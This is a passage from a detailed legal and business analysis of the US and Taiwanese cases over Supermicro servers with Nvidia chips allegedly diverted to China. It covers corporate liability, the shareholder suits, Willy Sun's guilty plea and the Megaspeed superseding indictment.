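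The statement that Supermicro's compliance personnel "acted in good faith" is harder to reconcile with the allegations about the "friendly" auditor of late 2024 and the auditor whom Company-1 entertained in August 2025. Supermicro did discipline and dismiss employees for breaking its policies or code of conduct, but it said they worked in sales, technical support and business development. Perhaps the "friendly" auditor came from one of those departments, which would remove part of the contradiction. Otherwise, the investigators either did not accept the prosecutors' account or applied a loose standard of good faith.

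Mark Newman, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, told Gerut that the company had "basically said, 'nothing to see here.'" Gerut noted that the announcement mentioned neither the grand jury subpoena Supermicro received in June nor the investigation in Taiwan, though it referred to cooperation with unspecified "ongoing investigations". The board adopted all the investigators' recommendations on export compliance without saying what they were.

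The finding about Liang and his colleagues still deserves some weight. Outside lawyers with a reputation to protect spent four months investigating, and a company that misleads investors about the result risks a fraud claim. But the lawyers could not force former employees or customers to talk or search Company-1's phones. A grand jury can obtain much more of this evidence, at least from people and companies in the United States.

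### When a company is liable for its executives

Fortune (2026) pointed out in May that a company left out of an indictment still faces some legal risk. Since *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), federal courts have held a company criminally liable for a crime by an employee or other agent acting within the scope of the job and intending, at least in part, to benefit the company. The agent does not have to be senior, and the company's other managers do not have to know about the crime.

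Liaw's job was to win orders and get them delivered, and prosecutors say his motive was to raise sales, which would have benefited Supermicro. If a jury accepts that account and convicts him, prosecutors will already have proved most of what they would need against the company. Sun's guilty plea is less useful to them because Supermicro calls him a contractor, and they would have to show that he was acting for Supermicro and not just for the brokers and buyers.

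Supermicro could not escape liability just by proving that Liaw deceived its compliance staff. In *United States v. Ionia Management* (2009), the crew of a tanker had dumped oily waste at sea and falsified the ship's records. The federal appeals court for New York upheld the shipping company's conviction and ruled that prosecutors did not have to prove the company lacked an effective compliance programme. A company has a defence if the employee was working only for himself or for somebody else, for example by taking bribes to sell its goods too cheaply, but nobody has suggested that Company-1 underpaid for its servers.

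The claim to be a victim is more useful in persuading prosecutors not to bring charges. Under Justice Department guidelines, they should consider how widespread the wrongdoing was, whether management took part, how good the compliance programme was and how fully the company has cooperated. Supermicro can cite the holds its staff placed on Company-1's orders and the two audits, while prosecutors can cite Liaw's seat on the board. Cases like this often end in a deferred prosecution agreement, under which the government files charges and later drops them if the company pays a penalty and reforms.

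BIS could also seek a civil fine of up to about $1 billion for the spring 2025 shipments. If it showed that all the servers Company-1 bought were diverted, the maximum would rise to about $5 billion, or about two-fifths of Supermicro's market value after its shares fell. BIS usually settles for far less than the maximum.

Supermicro could contest even the smaller fine by arguing that it shipped the servers only to Southeast Asia, which required no licence, and that other people sent them on to China. BIS could reply that the servers were bound for China from the start and that Liaw's knowledge counts as the company's. A jury's decision about what Liaw knew therefore matters a good deal to Supermicro.

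BIS can also take away a company's right to export. When it cut ZTE off from American suppliers in April 2018, ZTE halted its main operations within weeks. A similar order could hurt Supermicro more than a fine, because the company ships servers from the United States to customers around the world. BIS might hesitate to impose one on a large American manufacturer.

### The earlier warnings

Prosecutors deciding whether to charge a company also look at its record. Supermicro pleaded guilty in 2006 over exports to Iran, but Justice Department guidance gives less weight to convictions more than ten years older than the new conduct. The events of 2024 may be more awkward for the company because the alleged scheme was already under way.

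In August 2024 Hindenburg Research, a short seller (an investor that profits when a share price falls), accused Supermicro of manipulating its accounts and failing to control its exports. The export claims were mainly about Russia, where Hindenburg said Supermicro products had kept arriving after the invasion of Ukraine. Liang replied that the report contained false or inaccurate statements. The Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sent subpoenas late that year. Supermicro disclosed them in *Note 13. Commitments and Contingencies* of its accounts for the year to June 2025, and said nobody had faced charges.

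The board's 2024 review, led by Susie Giordano, cleared the company on exports as well as accounting. It covered more than 9 million documents and 68 interviews, according to Fortune (2024). Its work on exports was less thorough. Tech Monitor reported that some of the export conclusions relied on earlier compliance assessments rather than fully independent findings. If those assessments had accepted a customer's paperwork at face value, the review could have repeated the mistake.

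The review also recommended separating the jobs of general counsel and chief compliance officer and hiring more compliance and legal staff. Supermicro's directors therefore had this advice in December 2024, four or five months before the $510 million worth of servers allegedly went to China. Another recommendation was to replace the chief financial officer, David Weigand, immediately, but Gerut reported that he was still in the job 20 months later. That gives investors some reason to doubt that the board will act quickly on the 2026 recommendations.

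### Subpoenas and shareholder suits

In 2026 Supermicro received the grand jury subpoena that helped delay Liaw's trial. It also received a subpoena from the SEC, whose staff wanted documents about customers, including Company-1. The SEC does not enforce export controls, so it is presumably interested in what Supermicro told shareholders about its sales and compliance. A subpoena does not mean an agency suspects the company that receives it.

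Shareholders began suing within a week of the arrests. Apurva Bhuva filed a *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Federal Securities Laws* (2026) against Supermicro, Liang and Weigand in Northern California on 25 March, and the Hialeah pension fund sued on 8 April. In July, Judge Jacqueline Corley combined the related cases and chose three investors to lead them: the Mississippi public employees' pension fund and the Nordic fund managers Handelsbanken and Storebrand. The three filed an amended complaint on 9 October, according to BLB&G's *City of Hialeah Employees' Retirement System v. Super Micro Computer, Inc*.

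To win, the shareholders must prove that Supermicro made a materially false or misleading statement, that it did so knowingly or with extreme recklessness, and that they lost money when the truth came out. The 33% fall will help them prove the loss. They will have more trouble proving knowledge, because Liaw did not usually speak to investors. They may argue that his knowledge counts as the company's. The federal appeals court for California accepted a similar argument in *In re ChinaCast Education* (2015), even though the executive had been looting his own company. But he was the chief executive and had made the false statements himself.

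According to BLB&G's notice to shareholders, the indictment alleges that most of the $2.5 billion worth of servers ended up in China. The Justice Department's announcements identify only $510 million worth as having gone there. BLB&G is suing for damages, so it has an interest in the broader description.

The most specific allegations against another executive concern Chen. According to ServerNews' *Акционеры подали иск против Supermicro* (2026), a Russian account of a Telegraph report, the shareholders say she decided how many racks of Nvidia equipment each customer received and must have known about the diversion. They also say some of her correspondence concerned GPUs whose serial numbers later turned up among those diverted to China. Supermicro denies she took part in allocating GPUs and says she left by her own choice.

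The claims attracted attention partly because in March 2026 Chen married Jay Puri, who then ran Nvidia's global sales and oversaw its chip allocation. She told The Wall Street Journal that she had "never had to rely on personal relationships for professional gain". The New Indian Express' *Former Nvidia executive under scanner over sale of servers to China* (2026), which relayed the Journal's report, added that the FBI had asked a person familiar with Supermicro about several senior executives, including Chen. She faces no criminal charge. Correspondence about particular GPUs would show that she dealt with an order, as a chief growth officer might with any large customer, but not that she knew where the machines were going.

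Judge Edward Davila dismissed a different shareholder suit on 30 September but allowed the plaintiffs to amend their complaint, according to BLB&G's *In re Super Micro Computer, Inc. Securities Litigation*. That suit accused Supermicro of violating an earlier settlement with the SEC over accounting, and Law360's *Super Micro Fraud Suit Dismissed Over Vague Allegations* reported that the judge found the claims vague. The two suits are easy to confuse because the accounting suit also cites a share fall of nearly 33%, which followed news about Supermicro's financial controls. The dismissal has little bearing on the suit about exports.

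### The Taiwanese indictment

Taiwan began its own investigation of Supermicro servers in 2026. In May, prosecutors sought to detain three people suspected of using forged documents to export Nvidia chips to China. Around the start of July, the authorities also detained four Supermicro employees for questioning. Matt Thauberger, the company's chief revenue officer, told customers in a letter on 1 July that Supermicro was not a target and had been cooperating for months. He described its "multi-tier distribution model", in which many products pass through distributors before they reach a user, as an industry-wide challenge (Thauberger, 2026).

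On 24 August, four days after Supermicro announced the results of its internal investigation, prosecutors in Keelung indicted nine people. Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026) reported eight, possibly because only eight faced the main charges. Those indicted included a distribution manager at Nvidia's Taiwan office, two sales managers at Supermicro's Taiwan branch, and the chief executive of Albatron Technology, a Supermicro distributor. The Nvidia manager, surnamed Chang, is not the Supermicro manager named Chang who was charged in New York. TaiwanPlus' *Nvidia Manager Among Nine Indicted Over China Chip Sales* described the Nvidia employee as a senior manager and reported that one suspect was still at large.

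Prosecutors say 74 servers reached China. Fifty went through Indonesia, 16 went directly, and eight went through Japan and Hong Kong, according to PBS. An attempt to send another 56 failed, and those machines are still in Taiwan. TaiwanPlus reported that the servers contained Blackwell GPUs, the generation that includes the B200. At roughly $500,000 per B200 server, the 74 would be worth about $37 million and all 130 about $65 million.

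Eight of the nine face charges of breach of trust and document forgery, the Taipei Times (2026) reported. Prosecutors said that breaking the US chip rules is not in itself a crime in Taiwan, according to an AFP report in The Korea Times (2026), which helps explain the choice of charges. Accounts of the possible sentences differ. AFP reported that prosecutors wanted up to five years for seven of the defendants, while PBS reported that they wanted the five-year maximum for four. Both could be right if the other three face shorter terms. TaiwanPlus reported possible sentences of up to six years. It also listed illegal exports among the charges, which is hard to reconcile with the prosecutors' explanation.

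Under Taiwanese law, a person commits breach of trust by harming someone whose affairs they have a duty to manage. The employer is therefore the injured party under this charge, much as in Liang's letter, whereas an American court could hold the employer liable for the same conduct. The charge supports Supermicro's version only slightly, because Taiwanese prosecutors had few others to choose from.

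Supermicro called the two arrested sales managers former employees and said its cooperation with the authorities had led to their arrests. The two may be among the sales staff it dismissed after the internal investigation. *Super Micro Gets Swept Up in Spreading Nvidia Scandal* (Duprey, 2026) reports that in November Singapore disputed Supermicro's account of its cooperation in the Megaspeed affair. Supermicro says Megaspeed was never a customer.

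Nvidia's spokesman, Patrick Rutherford, said the company would work with the Taiwanese authorities "to help them resolve the allegations as quickly as possible". The charge against one of its managers is a new problem for Nvidia, because in the New York case, as prosecutors described it in March, every alleged conspirator worked for Supermicro, for Company-1 or as a broker.

The Taiwanese and American cases have the same manufacturer and similar products, but the shipments do not appear to overlap.

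| | New York case, as charged in March | Keelung case |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged route | Taiwan to Company-1 in Southeast Asia, then China | Through Indonesia, through Japan and Hong Kong, or directly to China |
| Servers said to have reached China | At least $510 million worth, probably 1,000 or more | 74 |
| Supermicro employees charged | Liaw and Chang | Two sales managers, surnamed Lin and Wang |
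| Main charges | Conspiracy to violate export controls, to smuggle and to defraud the United States | Breach of trust and document forgery |

The Next Web's *Taiwan moves to detain three over alleged illegal high-end AI server exports* connected the people detained in May to the network that American prosecutors had described. It supported this by recounting the March charges against Liaw, Chang and Sun. Neither government has publicly confirmed the connection. The two cases could overlap, because 50 servers in the Taiwanese case passed through Indonesia and US prosecutors have said only that Company-1 is in "Southeast Asia". But Bloomberg has identified Company-1 as a Thai company, which makes an overlap less likely, and even if all 50 servers had gone to Company-1, they would be a tiny part of what it bought.

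## The guilty plea and the Megaspeed charges, October to December 2026

Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, the outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer", pleaded guilty in federal court in Manhattan on 8 October 2026. Two months later, prosecutors unsealed a superseding indictment that accuses Liaw of selling servers through a second channel, for a Singapore cloud computing company called Megaspeed and for customers in China. The Megaspeed charges are still allegations.

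### What Sun admitted

The plea became public the day after the hearing, when the court unsealed documents, according to MLex's *Supermicro consultant pleads guilty in US to role in AI server diversion*. Sun pleaded guilty to conspiring to violate export controls, to smuggle goods out of the United States, to defraud the government and to obstruct justice. The first three matched the March charges, and the fourth was new.

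Before accepting a guilty plea, a federal judge must find that the facts support it, and usually asks the defendant to describe what he did. Press reports have not quoted Sun's description. The plea establishes that he agreed with at least one other person to export servers illegally and to obstruct justice, but not that he admitted every act prosecutors attribute to him, such as moving the serial-number stickers or introducing himself to a US official as "Michael".

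Prosecutors date the start of the scheme to around October 2023, AsiaOne reported. BIS extended its chip rules that month to many more countries and to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. Sun's plea does not necessarily mean he took part from the beginning, because a person who joins a conspiracy late is still guilty of it.

### Whether Sun is cooperating

Sun pleaded guilty as part of a deal with prosecutors, according to *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026), which cites Bloomberg. Neither side has made the terms public, and Sun's lawyer declined to comment. The deal might require Sun to testify against Liaw, or it might only settle how prosecutors will treat him at sentencing in return for avoiding a trial.

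The timetable suggests that Sun is cooperating with prosecutors. The court will sentence him in September 2027, eleven months after his plea and about six months after Liaw's trial is due to start. Federal judges often sentence a defendant within three or four months of a guilty plea, but if the defendant is going to testify, prosecutors usually ask the judge to wait until after the testimony, so that the sentence can reflect how much he helped.

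The charges Sun admitted also suggest that he is cooperating. He pleaded guilty to all three counts he faced and to an additional one, while a defendant who bargains only for a shorter sentence often pleads guilty to fewer counts than he faced. Manhattan prosecutors generally require a cooperating witness to admit all his crimes, including uncharged ones. In exchange, they can tell the judge that he gave "substantial assistance", which allows a sentence below the federal guidelines range.

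Sun is probably cooperating, but there are other explanations. A complicated case can delay any sentencing, and Sun may have had little to bargain with because surveillance cameras allegedly recorded him preparing dummy servers.

### What the plea proves against Liaw

Sun's plea does not by itself prove anything against Liaw. A conspiracy needs at least two people, so someone else must have agreed to the plan, but that person could have been Broker-1, Chang or an executive at Company-1.

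The jury at Liaw's trial may not hear what Sun said when he pleaded guilty. In *Crawford v. Washington* (2004), the Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors generally cannot use such formal statements unless the defendant has had a chance to cross-examine the person who made them. Later that year, in *United States v. McClain*, the federal appeals court for New York applied that ruling to conspirators' guilty pleas, which it had previously let prosecutors read out to show that a conspiracy existed. Sun would therefore have to testify in person for the jury to hear his account.

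Sun's testimony could be very valuable to prosecutors because his messages with Liaw are ambiguous. He could tell the jury, for example, whether Liaw knew that the machines in the warehouses were replicas when Liaw called the result of the August 2025 audit "spectacular".

Liaw's lawyers would argue that Sun has a strong incentive to say what prosecutors want to hear and has admitted conspiring to obstruct justice. A federal jury can convict on an accomplice's testimony alone if it believes him beyond a reasonable doubt, but prosecutors will want messages or shipping records that support Sun's account. They would also have to disclose any promises they made to Sun.

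### The trial date

In June Judge Ramos moved Liaw's trial from November 2026 to March 2027 because of the grand jury subpoena to Supermicro, as both Rubenfeld and Fortune (2026) reported.

Prosecutors announced no change to the trial schedule when they unsealed the new indictment on 8 December, so March 2027 was still the latest public trial date. Liaw's lawyers now have about three months to prepare for allegations about a second set of orders. In *United States v. Rojas-Contreras* (1985), the Supreme Court held that a superseding indictment does not automatically restart a defendant's minimum 30-day preparation period, but judges can allow more time when fairness requires it. Ramos has already postponed the trial once over new documents, and he might well do so again over the new charges.

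The other two defendants are unlikely to delay Liaw's trial. Constantin reported that Chang had not appeared in court by October, and Shao is also a fugitive. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Crosby v. United States* (1993) that a federal court cannot start the trial of an absent defendant. Unless the authorities catch one of them soon, Liaw will be tried alone.

### The new indictment and Shuwei Shao

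The December indictment charges Liaw, Chang and Shao with the same three conspiracies as in March. It does not charge Megaspeed, Supermicro or Nvidia. Liaw and Chang face the same maximum sentences as before, but prosecutors can now use a second group of sales to prove the charges. Public accounts of the indictment describe Liaw's part in those sales in some detail but include little about Chang's.

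Shao is 52 and a Chinese citizen. CBS News' *Executive who worked with Megaspeed charged with diverting Nvidia tech to China* describes him as the head of an unnamed Chinese electronics company. According to Inquisitr, prosecutors allege that he financed the purchase of Nvidia-equipped servers for Megaspeed and its customers, coordinated their shipment to China, and used companies he owned to hide whom the orders were for. He is probably in China, which has no extradition treaty with the United States. The Associated Press could not establish whether he had a lawyer.

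The Justice Department's announcement included pictures of Shao and Liaw smiling with their thumbs up, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). The pictures will make it hard for Liaw to claim that he barely knew Shao, but they prove little else, since executives often pose with customers.

The announcement also refers to the servers as "Super Intelligence Technology", where the March announcement used "Artificial Intelligence Technology". "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for all AI, so the change does not mean that more advanced machines were involved.

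### What Megaspeed is

Alice Huang founded Megaspeed in 2023. Nvidia gave it a coveted approval within four days, and it became the chipmaker's largest customer in Southeast Asia, according to *Nvidia’s Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026), a Bloomberg report published by Free Malaysia Today. Megaspeed is a neocloud, a company that fills data centres with GPUs and rents out the computing power. Its customers include Chinese companies that connect remotely.

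Prosecutors must distinguish this business from smuggling. In 2025 the chip rules mainly controlled where servers went and who bought them, so a Chinese company could often rent time on a GPU in Malaysia without anyone needing an export licence, although shipping the same GPU to Shanghai required one. A jury could therefore accept that Megaspeed served Chinese customers and still doubt that the servers left Southeast Asia.

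Megaspeed had at least some real data centre space. Its Malaysian unit, Speedmatrix, rented 18 megawatts of capacity from the data centre company DayOne, according to *DayOne ends Megaspeed unit contracts as Nvidia chip-smuggling probe deepens* (2026). That is enough for roughly 1,300 B200 servers or 1,800 H200 servers, not counting cooling. Megaspeed could therefore have shown a supplier a working site, whereas Company-1 allegedly needed fake leases to show that it had room for its purchases. But the space may already have been full, and a company with real data centres can still send some of its servers elsewhere. DayOne told lenders in late November 2026 that it was ending the contracts, after the US government added the tenant to a trade blacklist.

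Megaspeed's ownership could also matter, because BIS's 2023 ownership rule covers even servers that stay in Malaysia if the buyer has a Chinese parent. *The 'Red Flags' Behind Nvidia Customer Megaspeed* (Ganguly, 2026) uses corporate records to trace a complex network of companies connecting Megaspeed to past Chinese state investment. Past investment does not make the company Chinese under the rule, which depends on where the parent is based. When they announced the charges, prosecutors relied on the simpler allegation that servers went to China.

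### The hold and the Japanese company

Supermicro's compliance staff placed a hold on Megaspeed around late February 2025. Prosecutors allege that Liaw still kept working with Shao to obtain servers for Megaspeed and its customers in China. According to the indictment, Sun told Liaw that Megaspeed was not a Supermicro customer because it could not pass the company's compliance process.

Inquisitr reported that Liaw allegedly responded by proposing that Sun go through a company in Japan to buy over 1,000 servers with Nvidia chips for Shao. He also allegedly texted that the real buyer was Megaspeed. If the text is authentic and Inquisitr's description of it is fair, it is more damaging than anything else from Liaw that is public. His messages to Company-1 about shipping before May 2025 were consistent with a genuine customer in a hurry, but this text would show him arranging to put another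 company's name on an order when he knew that his own compliance staff had blocked the real buyer.

Choosing Japan may also have avoided a licence requirement. Exporters then expected the AI Diffusion Rule to take effect in May 2025. Under the rule, a Southeast Asian company would have needed a licence for a large order, but Japan was among 18 close allies that were largely exempt. The date of Liaw's request is not public, so this is only a possible motive. Japanese buyers also attracted less suspicion than the Southeast Asian companies that Nvidia had asked its distributors to spot-check.

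The alleged text does not establish that Liaw agreed to send anything to China, because Megaspeed is in Singapore. He could say that he was evading an overcautious compliance department to win a sale to a legitimate cloud company with data centres in Malaysia. The power capacity that Megaspeed rented makes this defence more plausible than it would be for Company-1.

Shao's role makes it less plausible. A Singapore cloud company that wanted servers for Malaysia had no obvious need for the head of a Chinese electronics company to finance them and coordinate shipment. Prosecutors must still show what Liaw knew about Shao's business and about where the machines were going. Sun, whom Liaw allegedly asked to place the order, would be the natural witness.

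Prosecutors say the defendants procured servers and diverted them to China, but the public accounts do not state how many of the 1,000 or more servers in the Japanese order arrived there. The Free Malaysia Today article reports that two Chinese firms installed Nvidia's Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang. This supports the general claim that such chips reached China, but the article does not trace them to Supermicro, Shao or the Japanese company.

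The separate Taiwanese prosecution also involves servers that allegedly passed through Japan, but only eight, and no public document connects the two routes.

### The messages between Liaw and Shao

On about 1 April 2025, Liaw thanked Shao for "bringing big business!" Later that month, Inquisitr reported, Liaw wanted to see "a picture of the beautiful boss". Shao replied with a group photo that included the former chief executive and chairperson of Megaspeed. Liaw asked whether the photo showed the Megaspeed boss's home, and Shao answered, "Mm-hmm."

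The exchange is friendly gossip, and neither man mentions a shipment in the parts that Inquisitr quotes. The date matters because Supermicro had put Megaspeed on hold about two months earlier, and Liaw's question suggests that he still associated Shao with the company. The messages were also sent during the weeks of the alleged surge in shipments from Company-1 to China. If prosecutors are right about both channels, Liaw was moving servers through both at the same time.

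Nvidia put Megaspeed on its no-sell list in June 2025. This was a supplier's decision, not a legal ban, and it is unclear whether Liaw knew about it. In July, Liaw told Shao that Supermicro was opening orders for servers with Nvidia chips. He wrote, "Boss, can you quickly order 256 servers?" and urged him to win market share early.

The wording suggests that Liaw was selling a newly released model and wanted Shao to be among the first to get it. At roughly $300,000 to $500,000 a server, the order would have been worth about $77 million to $128 million. It is unclear from Inquisitr's account whether Shao placed the order. The message does not mention Megaspeed or China, so prosecutors will need other evidence to show who the servers were for.

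Liaw counted in servers in July, which makes it a little more likely that his January offer to Company-1 of "512 x B200" also meant whole servers rather than GPUs.

In October 2025 The New York Times published an article on Alice Huang. The headline was a question about whether China was buying banned Nvidia chips. Liaw took a screenshot and sent it to Shao. Shao replied with a sobbing emoji. Two months earlier, a broker had sent Liaw news of smuggling arrests, and Liaw had replied in much the same way.

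By then Liaw knew that people suspected Megaspeed. A jury could infer that the two men were worried about exposure, but the article Liaw read in October does not prove what he knew in the spring, when he allegedly arranged the Japanese order. The article would be stronger evidence if prosecutors showed that he sought further business from Shao after reading it.

### The alleged military ties

The Justice Department says one of Shao's companies develops components for Chinese missile and radar systems. Prosecutors also allege that he concealed orders for customers that included a conglomerate with ties to the Chinese military. They have not publicly named either company.

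The first allegation describes another part of Shao's business, and a man who sells missile components may also sell computers to civilian buyers. The second involves the servers more closely because it concerns a customer, but "ties" can mean anything from ownership by the armed forces to a single supply contract. The US Attorney, Jamie McDonald, said only that Megaspeed's customers included "those with ties to the Chinese military". The Korea Times, carrying an AFP report, went further and wrote that the defendants allegedly directed chips to the Chinese military. Prosecutors have not publicly described any particular server being used for weapons work.

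Prosecutors do not have to prove military use to convict Liaw, because the servers needed a licence to go to China whoever was going to use them. But evidence of a military customer would make the offence look more serious to a judge at sentencing, since BIS justified the chip controls partly on military grounds. It could also prejudice a jury against Liaw if he knew nothing about that customer, and his lawyers may ask Ramos to limit what jurors hear about it.

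### How these orders relate to the $2.5 billion

The $2.5 billion figure is the total of Company-1's purchases in the March charges, and the public parts of those charges do not mention Megaspeed. Some reports nevertheless linked the figure to Shao, the new defendant. *CEO linked to Megaspeed charged with conspiring to divert Nvidia chips* (2026), a Euronews story, says that he conspired to divert around $2.5 billion worth of servers.

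| | Orders through Company-1 | Orders involving Shao |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer on paper | A Southeast Asian company | A Japanese company, and companies that Shao owned |
| Alleged real customers | Customers in China | Megaspeed and customers in China |
| Size | About $2.5 billion in purchases | More than 1,000 servers through Japan, and 256 that Liaw proposed in July 2025 |
| Amount that prosecutors say reached China | At least $510 million worth | No public figure |

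The $2.5 billion almost certainly excludes the Japanese order, because it covers only Company-1's purchases and prosecutors place Company-1 in Southeast Asia. A thousand servers would be worth roughly $300 million to $500 million, which would bring the sales in question to about $2.8 billion to $3 billion. It is less certain whether the $2.5 billion includes Shao's other orders, because he could also have bought machines from Company-1 or been one of the customers behind it, though no public document shows that he was.

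The second channel leaves it unclear whether this is the largest export control violation in US history. Prosecutors say Company-1 sent $510 million worth of servers to China. Adding the 1,000 servers from the second channel brings the total to about $810 million to $1 billion, if all of them arrived. That is slightly less than the $1.1 billion in hard drives that Seagate sold to Huawei.

Prosecutors have combined the two channels in the same three counts, so Liaw's lawyers could argue that Company-1 and Shao were separate customers whose dealings do not form one conspiracy. They could cite *Kotteakos v. United States* (1946), in which prosecutors had charged a group of loan frauds as a single conspiracy, although many of the borrowers had nothing in common except the broker who arranged the loans. The Supreme Court overturned the convictions of borrowers whom the jury had judged partly on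 other people's frauds.

The argument would help Shao more than Liaw. If Shao had no part in the dummy servers in Company-1's warehouses, he would not want a jury to blame him for them. Liaw, like the broker in *Kotteakos*, allegedly took part in both channels, and prosecutors can point out that Sun worked with him on both. Liaw's greater danger is that jurors who are unsure about one set of orders will be persuaded by the other.

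### The replies from Megaspeed and Nvidia

Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing. Before the indictment, it said that it ran a "legitimate and lawful business" and was conducting an internal inquiry. The company is not a defendant, so it may never have to answer the allegations in this case, although prosecutors could still charge it. Broadband Breakfast's *Chinese CEO Working on Behalf of Megaspeed Diverted Nvidia Chips to China* (2026), which carries the Associated Press report, describes the indictment as the Trump administration's most definitive allegation yet that Megaspeed facilitated smuggling.

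Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has acknowledged an affair with Alice Huang. Attorney General Todd Blanche said the Justice Department had no evidence that Jensen Huang had broken the law. The indictment neither names nor charges Alice Huang. It refers several times to an unnamed "Owner-1" who appears to match her description, the Associated Press reported, but it alleges no wrongdoing by her.

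In early December, days before prosecutors unsealed the charges, Jensen Huang told lawmakers that Nvidia had not developed evidence that Megaspeed diverted its chips, and promised to "get to the bottom" of whether Megaspeed and its affiliates had done so. Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed about 18 months earlier. A supplier can drop a customer on suspicion alone, but Nvidia has had a long time to look for evidence. Criminal investigators can obtain private messages and bank records that Nvidia cannot, and the allegation about the Japanese company depends on such records. Nvidia's own sales records might have shown only a thousand servers going to a customer in Japan.
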